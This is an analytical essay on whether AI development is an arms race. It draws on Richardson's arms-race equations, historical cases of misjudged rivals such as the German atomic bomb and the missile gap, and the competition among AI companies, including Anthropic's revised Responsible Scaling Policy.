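A false belief about a rival can cause a larger buildup than a real race. If the first side wrongly believes its rival is at 40, it builds to 30, which is 50% more than it would have built against a rival that was really reacting to it. If the rival does react, with *l* at 0.5, it responds to the 30 by building to 25, so the mistake creates part of the threat that the first side imagined.

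With *k* and *l* at 1.2, the build-up never ends. Suppose both sides start at 10. Each sees the other's 10 and aims for 22, then sees 22 and aims for about 36, then about 54, in ever larger steps. With *k* and *l* at 0.5, both sides go from 10 to 15 to 17.5, in ever smaller steps that level off at 20. But if *l* drops to 0 while *k* stays at 1.2, the rival stops reacting and stays at 10, so the first side stops at 22. A higher *k* would only make it stop at a higher level.

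In general, runaway growth requires *kl* > *ab*. If the first side adds one unit, the rival aims for *l*/*b* more, which leads the first side to aim for *kl*/*ab* more. If that figure is above 1, each round of increases is larger than the last. If either *k* or *l* is 0, the first side's increase doesn't lead it to add any more. This is the mathematical version of the claim that a race needs two participants, since one side alone can arm heavily out of fear but its growth cannot run away.

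The two sides do not have to react equally. If one responds very strongly, with *k* at 3, a rival with an *l* of only 0.4 is enough to set off runaway growth, since 3 × 0.4 is 1.2. Unequal reactions are common when the stakes are unequal. Dawkins and Krebs called this the life-dinner principle, because the rabbit is running for its life and the fox only for its dinner. So evidence that one side responds only weakly does not rule out a race if the other is frightened enough.

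A race can also start when the rival has no grievance of its own. If *h* is 0 and the first side has no arms, the rival has no reason to arm and stays unarmed. But once the first side starts building, strong reactions on both sides still produce runaway growth.

More participants also make instability more likely. Smith notes that three countries can be unstable as a group even when every pair among them would be stable. Suppose *a* and *b* are 1 and everyone reacts with a strength of 0.6. Two countries settle down because 0.6 × 0.6 is 0.36, which is below 1. Three do not, because each reacts to two rivals, and 2 × 0.6 is 1.2, which is above 1. Similarly, several AI companies could push each other much further than any two of them would.

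The rule that both sides must react depends on Richardson's assumption that a large force makes further growth harder. If AI becomes good enough at AI research to speed up its own improvement, a larger *x* makes further growth easier, so *a* is in effect negative. The first side then grows without limit even if *k* is 0 and it has no rival. An intelligence explosion would therefore not be evidence that anyone was racing, even though it would look like an extreme race.

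Richardson claimed only that his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". They fit real spending less well than their fame suggests. Smith reports that most surveys have found little evidence of stable equations of this kind. India and Pakistan were among the better cases from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seemed to break down around the time both became nuclear powers. One reason for the poor fit is that the model is loose enough for researchers to keep trying different measures until they get the answer they expected. The *a* in the first equation, for example, might measure fatigue, bureaucratic inertia, or how fast a government moves towards a force it has already decided on. The equations are much more useful for showing what a claim about a race implies than for predicting budgets.

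### Build-ups that come from within

Richardson tested his model on military spending before the First World War. The two alliances' spending grew exponentially between 1908 and 1914, which he took as support for the model. But Smith points out that two countries' spending would grow the same way if each had an arms industry pressing for bigger budgets, or if both were arming against a third country. In AI, a new method that works can raise every developer's spending at once, even if none of them cares what the others do.

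Some scholars think most build-ups are like this. The German peace researcher Dieter Senghaas called the action-reaction account "at least highly dubious, if not completely false", citing research on how particular weapons came into being. He thought countries armed mainly because of the demands of their own armaments policy. In Richardson's terms, *k* and *l* are small, and *g* and *h* account for nearly all of the build-up. Nils Petter Gleditsch, another peace researcher, listed many explanations for why states acquire arms, of which reacting to a rival is only one. Others include domestic interest groups, authoritarian rule, the duties of leading an alliance, and the apparent need to find a use for new technology.

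The sharpest dispute of this kind was about the United States and the Soviet Union. In the 1970s many American experts believed that their own country's mistakes drove the nuclear arms race. American planners expected more Soviet missiles than the Soviet Union went on to build, and they added a margin for the worst case. They had committed to the larger force by the time they learned the truth. The third row of the table shows this case, in which the first side builds to 30 because it imagines a rival at 40.

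The strategist Albert Wohlstetter rejected the whole account in two articles. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (Wohlstetter, 1974), he complained that nobody had said what they were counting. It might be money, launchers, warheads, explosive power or accuracy, and these need not rise together. In the sequel, *Rivals, But No "Race"* (Wohlstetter, 1974), he denied that systematic overestimates had caused American forces to grow. He thought the Soviet Union was rushing ahead while the United States went slowly backwards, and that there could be no race "between parties moving in quite different directions" (quoted in the Arms Control Association's *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy*).

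Others read the record the opposite way. An article in The New York Review of Books called Wohlstetter a hard-liner and replied that government experts had usually overestimated the Soviet threat, and that officials then treated the worst case as the likely one. The dispute over estimates is important, but resolving it would settle less than either side supposed. If American estimates were too high, the United States was responding partly to a threat that didn't exist, but the Soviet Union could still have been responding to what the United States actually did.

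To tell whether the United States and the Soviet Union were reacting to each other, one has to look at what each did after the other changed course. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American defence think tank, argues that their moves often did not match, since some American programmes brought no Soviet reply and the Soviet Union sometimes built weapons when the United States had held back. This is good evidence against a simple spiral in which every move brings a countermove, but not evidence that the two countries ignored each other. The institute accepts that their programmes interacted, and a government can also respond years later or with a different weapon.

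In 1982, Gray agreed with Wohlstetter that the term misled people as much as it informed them, but still thought the public had some reason to believe in a nuclear arms race. Each superpower had named the other as its main adversary and was "almost desperately attentive" to the details of the other's programmes. On this evidence, the first three conditions were met and only the reaction was in doubt. Similarly, if officials in two countries talk about each other constantly, that doesn't establish that the countries are reacting to each other in AI.

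### Racing and having a reason to race

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh distinguished actual races from perceived ones. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts adds a distinction between what people are doing and what it is in their interest to do. Many people are trying to build AI very fast, but it does not follow that going very fast is the best move, even for someone who is completely selfish.

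Her first comparison is to a room full of chess champions who are playing aggressively, although all the prizes are for checkers. They are playing chess, but it is not a chess tournament in the sense that matters, and anyone there who wants a prize is making a bad mistake. In her second comparison, the one in her title, several cities are hauling wooden horses through their gates, each determined to get its horse in before its enemies do. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers, so a city needs to know more than that other cities are pulling too.

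People who call something a race may mean that there is an actual race, that there is a perceived one, or that going faster benefits the party that does it. Grace's cities are in an actual race, but going faster may not benefit them. A prospector who alone knows about a gold seam in unclaimed land has a reason to be quick but is not in a race, at least until others find out.

The prisoner's dilemma is economists' standard example of a situation that rewards racing. Each of two countries does better by arming, whatever the other does, so both arm and end up worse off than if neither had. Someone who says "we have no choice" about AI is usually claiming to be in a situation like that. Grace observes that people use the claim to justify imposing very high risks on everyone else and giving up on any agreement to slow down, since they assume the other side can never be persuaded to stop racing.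 Both justifications require the incentives to be those of a race. Showing that people are racing is not enough, because people who are racing by mistake might stop once they saw the mistake.

The image of the horse is imperfect because the Greek soldiers sacked only the city that let them in, whereas an AI that escaped human control might harm every country. If a rival is certain to pull its horse in, a city that leaves its own outside may not be much safer, and racing can start to look sensible again. But a second horse still adds to the danger. Suppose each horse independently has a 10 per cent chance of containing soldiers who would attack everybody. One horse puts both cities at a 10 per cent risk, and two put them at 19 per cent. A city that joins in needs to expect enough from the treasure to make up for nearly doubling the danger to itself.

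### A rival that has not started

The best reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh is that even if there is no race at present, a possible opponent gives a government reason to hurry. In his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote of what would happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party "mobilizes in the race to AGI", and argued that a lead of a few months could prove decisive. If he is right about the lead, a country that waits for proof that its rival is racing may get it too late. Ó hÉigeartaigh grants part of the premise. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes him as calling it plausible that AI could at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely.

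The reply is sound but limited, as Richardson's equations help to show. A rival can be dangerous without reacting to anyone, though by the definition used here that is not a race. If *l* is 0 and *h* is 40, the rival will build to 40 for its own reasons whatever the first side does, so restraint by the first side would not help. Showing that the rival is not racing therefore does not show that the first side can safely slow down.

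But the argument from a possible rival works only if the rival is likely enough to start by itself and running is not too likely to provoke it. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20 per cent chance that the rival will start unprompted and a 60 per cent chance that it will start if it sees the other side run. Running then gives the first side a head start but triples the chance that it will have a rival. Whether running is worthwhile depends on how long the head start lasts and what the leader can do with it.

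Some advocates of racing accept this and say their side would win anyway. The essayist Gwern, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, agrees that it might, because "it is easy to win a race when only one side is racing", but asks what it would do next. A country that reached AGI a year or two before its rival, and then stood by while the rival caught up, would have gained only that year or two, and might have created a determined competitor in the process.

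The possibility of a rival can also justify responses other than racing. A government could watch the rival closely, get better at detecting a change of course, and keep enough chips and electricity in reserve to speed up if it had to. How well this works depends on how much warning the government would get, and if Aschenbrenner is right about the few months, it might not get enough. A rival that saw the reserve of chips and power stations might also not believe that it was only a precaution, and might start building its own. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own defence look threatening to another, which responds in kind.

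## Past races in which the opponent was misjudged

Watching a possible rival can replace racing it only if the watcher can tell what the rival is doing. Twice in the mid-twentieth century, Americans hurried to build a weapon because they thought a dictatorship was ahead of them, when it was actually doing much less than they feared. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) presents these episodes, which were at least partly perceived races, as a warning to people who work on AI. Governments have also underestimated rivals that were working hard.

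### The German atomic bomb

Scientists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in late 1938, so physicists who had fled from Hitler had good reason to think Germany had a head start. According to the Nuclear Museum, many believed it might be up to two years ahead. In the summer of 1939 two of the refugees, Leo Szilard and Edward Teller, came up with the idea of a letter to President Roosevelt about atomic bombs and the need to secure uranium. Albert Einstein signed it, because Roosevelt would recognise his name. When an adviser delivered the letter that October, Roosevelt reportedly replied that the point was "to see that the Nazis don't blow us up".

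The letter led at first to modest spending rather than a crash programme, as the figures in Reed (2020), *Piles of piles*, show. The army and navy contributed $6,000 for graphite and other supplies. The government awarded research contracts worth about $300,000 in the year or so before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Work sped up in the second half of 1941, after British scientists reported that a bomb was feasible and an American committee estimated that bombs could be ready in three or four years. In March 1942 Roosevelt wrote that time was "very much of the essence". That August the army formally established the Manhattan Project, which eventually cost nearly $2 billion.

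By then the German army had already given up the uranium research it had taken over in September 1939. In December 1941, with German forces in trouble outside Moscow, it told the research institutes that the work was justified only if it was certain to produce something useful in the foreseeable future. At a conference on 16 December it decided to cut its funding sharply and return the project to a civilian research council. In June 1942 the physicist Werner Heisenberg told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that Germany could not build a bomb because it had no way to enrich uranium on a large scale.

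Belfield dates Germany's decision against an all-out effort to build an atomic bomb to June 1942 and attributes it to Hitler. But the biographical study *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)* describes the meeting with Speer as only confirming an earlier decision. Walker (2024), in *Selling Uranium*, also places the turning point in the previous winter, when a review found that Germany could not make atomic bombs in time to influence the war. The United States therefore committed to an all-out effort about eight months after Germany had decided against one.

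Historians still argue about how hard Germany tried to build an atomic bomb. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, conclude that Germany never started a bomb programme. It spent an estimated 10 million marks on uranium research, compared with 2 billion on the V-2 rocket. It produced less than 14 tonnes of uranium metal during the whole war, while one fairly small American reactor held 100 tonnes. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls worked out the physics of a bomb in Britain in a few days in 1940, but nobody in Germany did. Walker thinks the German scientists did try, if trying means making as much progress as they could with the materials they had. Popp and colleagues disagree sharply, but neither side thinks Germany attempted the huge industrial effort that a bomb required.

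The Allies could have guessed some of this from published German research. German journals published about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many of them by scientists a bomb project would have needed. Peierls surveyed the journals for the first few years of the war and concluded that Germany had "no crash program". Soviet scientists drew the same conclusion from a book about cosmic rays that Heisenberg edited. In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the American bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, noticed a German paper that suggested ignorance of a decisive point, but warned that the ignorance might be a pretence. As Popp and colleagues acknowledge, no prudent intelligence officer would have treated such clues as proof.

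Germany was also accumulating heavy water, which was alarming because the only use anyone could think of for it was to start a chain reaction in uranium, according to The New York Review of Books. In 1943 General Leslie Groves, who commanded the Manhattan Project, set up a mission called Alsos to follow the Allied armies and find out what the Germans had. In Strasbourg in late November 1944, the mission captured files that listed the German project's institutes and named its head. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific leader, concluded that the Germans had not built a bomb and probably would not build one soon, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*.

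Work at Los Alamos continued after it was clear that Germany would not succeed. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come with the British team, was the only scientist who then left on moral grounds, according to Holdren in *Retrospective*. Rotblat had joined to prevent a Nazi victory. In March 1944 he heard Groves remark over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. He also inferred from how long the Americans were taking that the Germans were unlikely to build a bomb first. But he could not rule out a German shortcut, as he explains in a passage quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*, so he stayed until he learned late in 1944 that Germany had abandoned its project. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

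The authorities did not want others to follow Rotblat in leaving. He recalls in *Rotblat Account* that the security staff had a file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He easily showed that parts of the file were invented, and the intelligence chief conceded that it was worthless but still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. Rotblat agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

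Rotblat later asked colleagues why they had stayed. Most often they said they were curious to see whether their calculations were right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most of them had no moral scruples and were content to let other people decide how to use their work. The argument about Japan was a serious reason to continue, but many of them had joined for a different reason. Popp and colleagues think that by 1944 the project had become so large that stopping was out of the question.

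### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. By December American intelligence agencies thought the Soviet missile programme might be a crash effort. Many Americans came to fear a "missile gap", in which the Soviet Union would have enough ICBMs to destroy America's bombers before they could retaliate.

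According to *The Growing Missile Gap*, the newspaper columnist Joseph Alsop predicted that the Soviet Union would have 1,000 ICBMs in 1961 and 2,000 in 1963, against 70 and then 130 American ones. The secret forecasts were lower but still far too high. Parkinson and Potter (1975), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history, compare several of them with the number of launchers that analysts later established. The forecasts of August 1960 appear in *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965* (1960) and *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

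| Date and source of estimate | Soviet ICBM launchers, mid-1961 | Soviet ICBM launchers, mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960, most agencies | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| August 1960, Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| August 1960, CIA | 150 | 400 |
| August 1960, Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| June 1961, most agencies | 50–100 | 150–300 |
| September 1961, most agencies | 10–25 (strength that month) | 75–125 |
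| Later count | 4 | 91 |

Even the Army and Navy, the sceptics in 1960, expected the Soviet Union to have twelve times as many launchers in mid-1961 as it did. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the United States never had fewer ICBMs in service than the Soviet Union during these years.

The Soviet Union was building missiles, but most were medium-range rather than intercontinental. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, an intelligence estimate from September 1961, put the number of Soviet medium-range launchers at 250 to 300, most within reach of Europe. The first Soviet ICBM was powerful and reliable but cumbersome, and its fuel could not stay in the rocket for long. American analysts inferred that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few and develop a better model. In October 1960 an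 early example of the new missile exploded at the test range. Agents later reported that the explosion had killed or injured hundreds of people, and launches there stopped for three months.

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the American mistake. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact in a paper that June. He also boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". When his son asked why he exaggerated, he replied that what mattered was that Americans believed in Soviet power.

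American intelligence agencies had reasons to doubt the missile gap well before satellites settled the matter. A panel of outside experts had expected the Soviet Union to conduct 20 to 30 ICBM tests between November 1958 and July 1959, but it had conducted only 15 by late August 1959. CIA analysts estimated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles would need up to half a million construction workers, and they found no sign of them. In 1960 they and their colleagues in other agencies examined about 95 possible launch sites and confirmed only the known test range. The Army argued that this lack of evidence was itself important evidence, but the Air Force, which believed that the Soviet Union wanted decisive military superiority, concluded that American intelligence was missing the missiles.

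Photographs could have settled the dispute, but the U-2 spy planes had not covered much of the Soviet Union. In May 1960 the Soviets shot one down on its way to photograph two suspected launch sites, which ended the flights. A satellite returned the first usable photographs that August. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for Britain and the United States, called the missile gap a hoax. Better photographs in June and July revealed two launch complexes, and in September the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. With these photographs, the agencies also made an accurate two-year forecast after years of large errors. They predicted 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, and the actual number was 91.

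Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND Corporation analyst who worked on nuclear war plans, had believed in the missile gap. He told The Real News that in August 1961 he heard that the head of Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's nuclear bombers, thought the Soviet Union had 1,000 ICBMs. The next month somebody in the Pentagon, in breach of security rules, told him it had four. Later analysis confirmed that number. Belfield attributes the figure of four to the June 1961 estimate, but US intelligence agencies estimated 50 to 100 in June and 10 to 25 in September.

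Ellsberg concluded from the news that the Soviet Union was not pursuing world conquest as Hitler had, because it could have built many more missiles and had not. The low number of missiles is strong evidence that Soviet leaders were not preparing a surprise attack to disarm the United States in about 1960. It is weaker evidence of general restraint, because they were waiting for a better missile and already had hundreds of launchers that could hit America's allies.

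According to Ellsberg, an official study of the new estimates found that American forces were still adequate, but nobody asked whether the United States was planning a larger force than it needed. The planned build-up went ahead, although Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, privately thought that about 400 missiles would be enough. He believed that Congress would impeach him if he asked for fewer than 1,000.

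### Belfield's lessons for AI

Belfield fears that capable, well-meaning people will one day persuade themselves that there is an "AGI gap" and campaign for a sprint to close it. He thinks the most likely version is an American project started out of fear of a Chinese one. At its peak, the Manhattan Project took 0.4 per cent of American GDP in a year, equivalent to about $84 billion when he wrote. If the rival turned out not to be racing, the project would mainly bring forward a dangerous technology before anyone had made it safe.

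Belfield sees a likeness between RAND and the people who now worry about AI. Ellsberg worked seventy-hour weeks in his first summer at RAND, and he and a young colleague did not join the pension plan because they did not expect to live long enough to collect. Belfield has heard people concerned about AI give the same reason for not taking pensions. People can work frantically on a real danger too, so the likeness does not show that those worried about AI are wrong. But their sense of urgency may make them slower to ask whether the opponent is real.

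His main advice is to be highly confident that a rival is sprinting before supporting a sprint. He also warns against secrecy. The missile gap supports that warning, but not quite in the way he describes. He thinks the high classification of the 1961 estimate kept the myth alive, but Alsop published its main finding within four days, and a Pentagon official said in a speech that October that there was no gap. Secrecy had done more harm earlier. Most of RAND's analysts did not know that the satellites existed, and the Air Force kept its list of suspected launch sites from the other agencies until the committee reviewing the evidence demanded it.

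Belfield also urges scientists not to give up their power too easily. One reader objected that the scientists of 1939 had used their power very effectively, but for a mistaken purpose. Belfield replied that he meant scientists should not join a campaign just because a race seems inevitable, and should be ready to leave when the reason for a project disappears. Rotblat did leave the Manhattan Project, but his reason was kept quiet, and his departure alone did not noticeably slow the work, though many departures, or public ones, might have.

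Other readers thought Belfield was judging with hindsight. One asked whether the United States and Germany had been in a race until 1942. The question has some merit, because both governments were funding nuclear research, and in mid-1942 teams in Leipzig and Chicago reached a similar stage in their experiments within a month or two of each other. Belfield answered that the race was not intense, because serious American funding began only in October 1941. A stronger objection is that, according to Popp and colleagues, the German work was never aimed at producing a bomb. The two countries were probably in a scientific race to start a chain reaction, which the Allies mistook for a race to a weapon.

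The objection that checking was hard in wartime is stronger. Nobody could inspect German laboratories, and a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been catastrophic, so even a modest chance of one could justify a large effort. Belfield accepts this and says the scientists were arguably right to act on what they knew at the time. His criticism applies better to the later years. The contracts before Pearl Harbor came to less than 0.02 per cent of the Manhattan Project's eventual cost. Almost all the money was still unspent when the German army backed out, so reliable news from Berlin in 1942 would have come in time to inform the decision to spend it.

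Belfield's estimates of what would have happened otherwise are much less certain. He thinks it plausible that the Manhattan Project brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade, and that fear of the missile gap brought ICBMs forward by about five years. But the United States tried to launch an ICBM in June 1957, two months before the Soviet announcement, so the alarm did not start the American programme, though it may have enlarged the force and sped up its deployment. A more cautious version of the argument, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, includes the caveats that some sprints are justified and that not every mistaken one is dangerous.

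### Rivals that were underestimated

After overestimating German progress toward an atomic bomb, the American government underestimated Soviet progress. The historian Vincent Houghton writes that American intelligence was shocked to discover in September 1949 that the Soviet Union had tested a bomb. According to Belfield, the United States had expected the Soviet Union to need a decade, but Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project had helped it finish much sooner. The United States also went from overestimating to underestimating Soviet forces after the missile gap. Wohlstetter complained in 1974 that it had since underestimated how many missiles and bombers the Soviet Union would deploy, and had done so for far longer than the roughly three years of the gap.

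The United States and the Soviet Union misjudged each other over biological weapons. President Nixon announced in November 1969 that the United States would give up its own, and in 1972 an international convention banned them. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Belfield treats this as another imaginary race, because Soviet leaders apparently assumed that the Americans would cheat. An outbreak of anthrax in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979 aroused Western suspicion, but Western governments grasped the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989. Disbelief in American restraint was only part of the reason the Soviet programme continued. Belfield notes that a large Soviet establishment also had a stake in the work.

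The United States was at first the only country in the race to the Moon. President Kennedy set the goal of a landing in May 1961, but the Soviet government did not approve a landing programme until August 1964. It then built a giant rocket, the N1, in secret. All four launches failed between 1969 and 1972, and after the Americans landed, Soviet officials denied that they had been competing. Many people in the West believed them for twenty years, until the truth came out in 1989, even though the American government had good evidence of a race from satellite photographs of the rocket.

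Khrushchev exaggerated the Soviet missile force, and his successors hid their Moon rocket. A government that wants to deter an enemy has a reason to look strong, while one that is breaking a treaty or has lost a contest has a reason to hide its efforts. An outsider therefore cannot assume that a rival always overstates its strength or always understates it.

### Why no base rate follows

These cases don't show how often governments race against imaginary opponents. Belfield chose the Manhattan Project and the missile gap because they illustrate the mistake, and he drew his account mainly from two books. When a reader pointed out that the opposite cases had not affected his conclusions, he agreed that his examples could not establish a pattern. He had wanted to give people a memorable story so that they would stop and check. The biological weapons programme, the Moon rocket and the Soviet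 bomb were likewise hand-picked to illustrate the opposite error.

These cases don't show how often governments misjudge their rivals. Estimating that would require a list of every time a government judged a rival's programme, including the many times it was about right. Those are hard to find because correct forecasts seldom become famous. The estimate would also depend on how one divides the cases. American forecasts of Soviet missiles were much too high in 1960, about right in late 1961 and, if Wohlstetter is correct, too low for years afterwards, which could count as one case or three. Judging whether China is racing today therefore requires evidence about China.

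These cases do support the more modest conclusion that well-informed people with access to secrets can be wrong about a rival by a factor of ten or more, in either direction. Good information is therefore very valuable, especially early on. In 1944 and 1961, the governments got it after their projects had gained workers, factories and political defenders, and neither changed course.

Getting such information about AI may be harder than counting launchers. The Bulletin article cites the engineer Missy Cummings, who warns that a country can fake advances in AI fairly easily, and that others may then spend heavily to match abilities that nobody has. Belfield suggests watching what is harder to hide, such as the location of computing power, government spending, and leading researchers who suddenly stop publishing. A sprint on the scale he fears would probably be visible in all of these, although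 a data centre alone would not reveal its owner's goal.

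## Competition between AI companies

AI companies' reasons for their decisions are easier to check than governments' reasons for building weapons, which often stay secret for decades. Lawsuits have made some executives' emails public, and the companies often explain their decisions themselves. These records help show whether the companies are actively racing.

### How the companies have reacted to each other

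OpenAI was founded as a rival to Google, which owned DeepMind, the London AI laboratory run by Demis Hassabis. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They founded OpenAI as a non-profit at the end of that year. The Decoder reports that in February 2016 Musk told another founder, Greg Brockman, that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind won. According to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, Musk feared that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship".

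These messages show only that OpenAI's founders believed they had a rival. But DeepMind seems to have reacted too, since Altman wrote that it was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI "to try to kill it". Altman was not a neutral source on DeepMind's motives. If he was right about the offers, though, the two laboratories were competing for the same people from the start.

Microsoft joined in for a similar reason. In 2019 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, sent Satya Nadella and Bill Gates a four-page email with the subject line "thoughts on OpenAI". Looking at OpenAI and Google's laboratories, he was struck by "the scale of their ambition" and feared that Microsoft was falling far behind. Fortune (2024) credits this exchange with starting Microsoft's investment in AI. The email became public only because of the American government's antitrust investigation of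 Google, so Scott was probably not writing to impress outsiders.

Google came under pressure when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and it became hugely popular. By late December, Google's management had reportedly declared a "code red" out of concern for the future of its search engine. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, moved some teams onto AI products, according to Business Insider's *Google's management has reportedly issued a 'code red'* (2022). Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 (Fortune, 2023). Pichai later confirmed the pressure inside the company and credited OpenAI with launching first, according to City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round*.

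Google may also have brought forward Bard's release because of ChatGPT, though the evidence for this is weaker. In Google's promotional material, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first photograph of a planet outside the solar system. HotHardware's *Google Employees Slam CEO For Rushed Dumpster Fire Reveal* quotes an employee who called the launch, along with recent layoffs, "rushed, botched, and myopic". This suggests Google hurried, but does not show when it would have released Bard without ChatGPT. Release dates also move for reasons unrelated to competitors. In the summer of 2026 American officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, and Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

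The emails and the code red are better evidence of a race than rising budgets, since they give a rival as the reason.

### Promises about competitors

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it feared that late-stage AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

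This promise is remarkable for a company because it amounts to agreeing to lose. If OpenAI kept it, two competitors would become one project and the pressure to cut corners would ease. But OpenAI decides whether a rival shares the right values and how close it is. Its founders started the company because they did not trust the leading laboratory, so their successors seem unlikely to readily accept that a competitor qualifies. The promise also covers only a rival that gets close before OpenAI does. If two laboratories were level, each could reasonably conclude that it was not the one that should stop.

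OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* restated the promise as one to assist others "instead of racing with them". Altman (2026) does not repeat the promise in *Our principles*, but expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That commits OpenAI to less, because two companies can collaborate on safety and still compete. However, the charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026, so the company has not openly withdrawn the promise.

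Anthropic has a different plan, which it calls a "race to the top". Dario Amodei, its chief executive, explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that this means adopting good safety practices and making competitors want to copy them, not building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. For example, when a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few people have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

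The best evidence for this idea is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for handling catastrophic risks. When Anthropic published the first version in September 2023, it promised to pause development if its models became more dangerous before it had adequate safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have now done so. Competitors were evidently paying attention, although publishing a similar document does not prove that a company became equally careful. California, New York and the European Union have also begun to require such frameworks, so not every company with one is following Anthropic's example.

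In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the unconditional part of its promise to pause dangerous AI development. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives competition as the reason. Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others with weaker safeguards carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

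Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it described "has not yet arisen". It was changing its policy because of what it expected competitors to do, much as Britain ordered extra dreadnoughts in 1909 because of what it expected from Germany. In a blog post, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that were not about competitors: tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the strictest safeguards might be impossible without help from governments.

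An appendix to the policy sets out how Anthropic will respond to its competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has strong safety measures | To match or exceed their safety, and delay as needed until it can |
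| One competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still includes an appendix on competitors. The table leaves out the case that people worry about most, in which a close competitor has weak safeguards and a highly capable model, meaning one that can automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that case, though its other safety commitments still apply.

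Holden Karnofsky, who led the February revision, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He believes it will reduce the risk from AI, and that some of the old requirements were distorting Anthropic's safety work. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats it as a matter of trust, because Anthropic had abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed when that would be dangerous. Both accounts are compatible with Anthropic being an active participant in the competition, since a company that copies its rivals' precautions and stops waiting when they catch up is responding to them in both cases.

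### A model of trading safety for speed

Anthropic's reasoning resembles the mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of the losers' precautions.

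The other variables describe the contest:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *µ* is the highest capability a team can have. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *µ*, so a large *µ* makes skill more important than cutting corners.
- *e* is enmity. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. If *e* is 0, it does not care who wins. If *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

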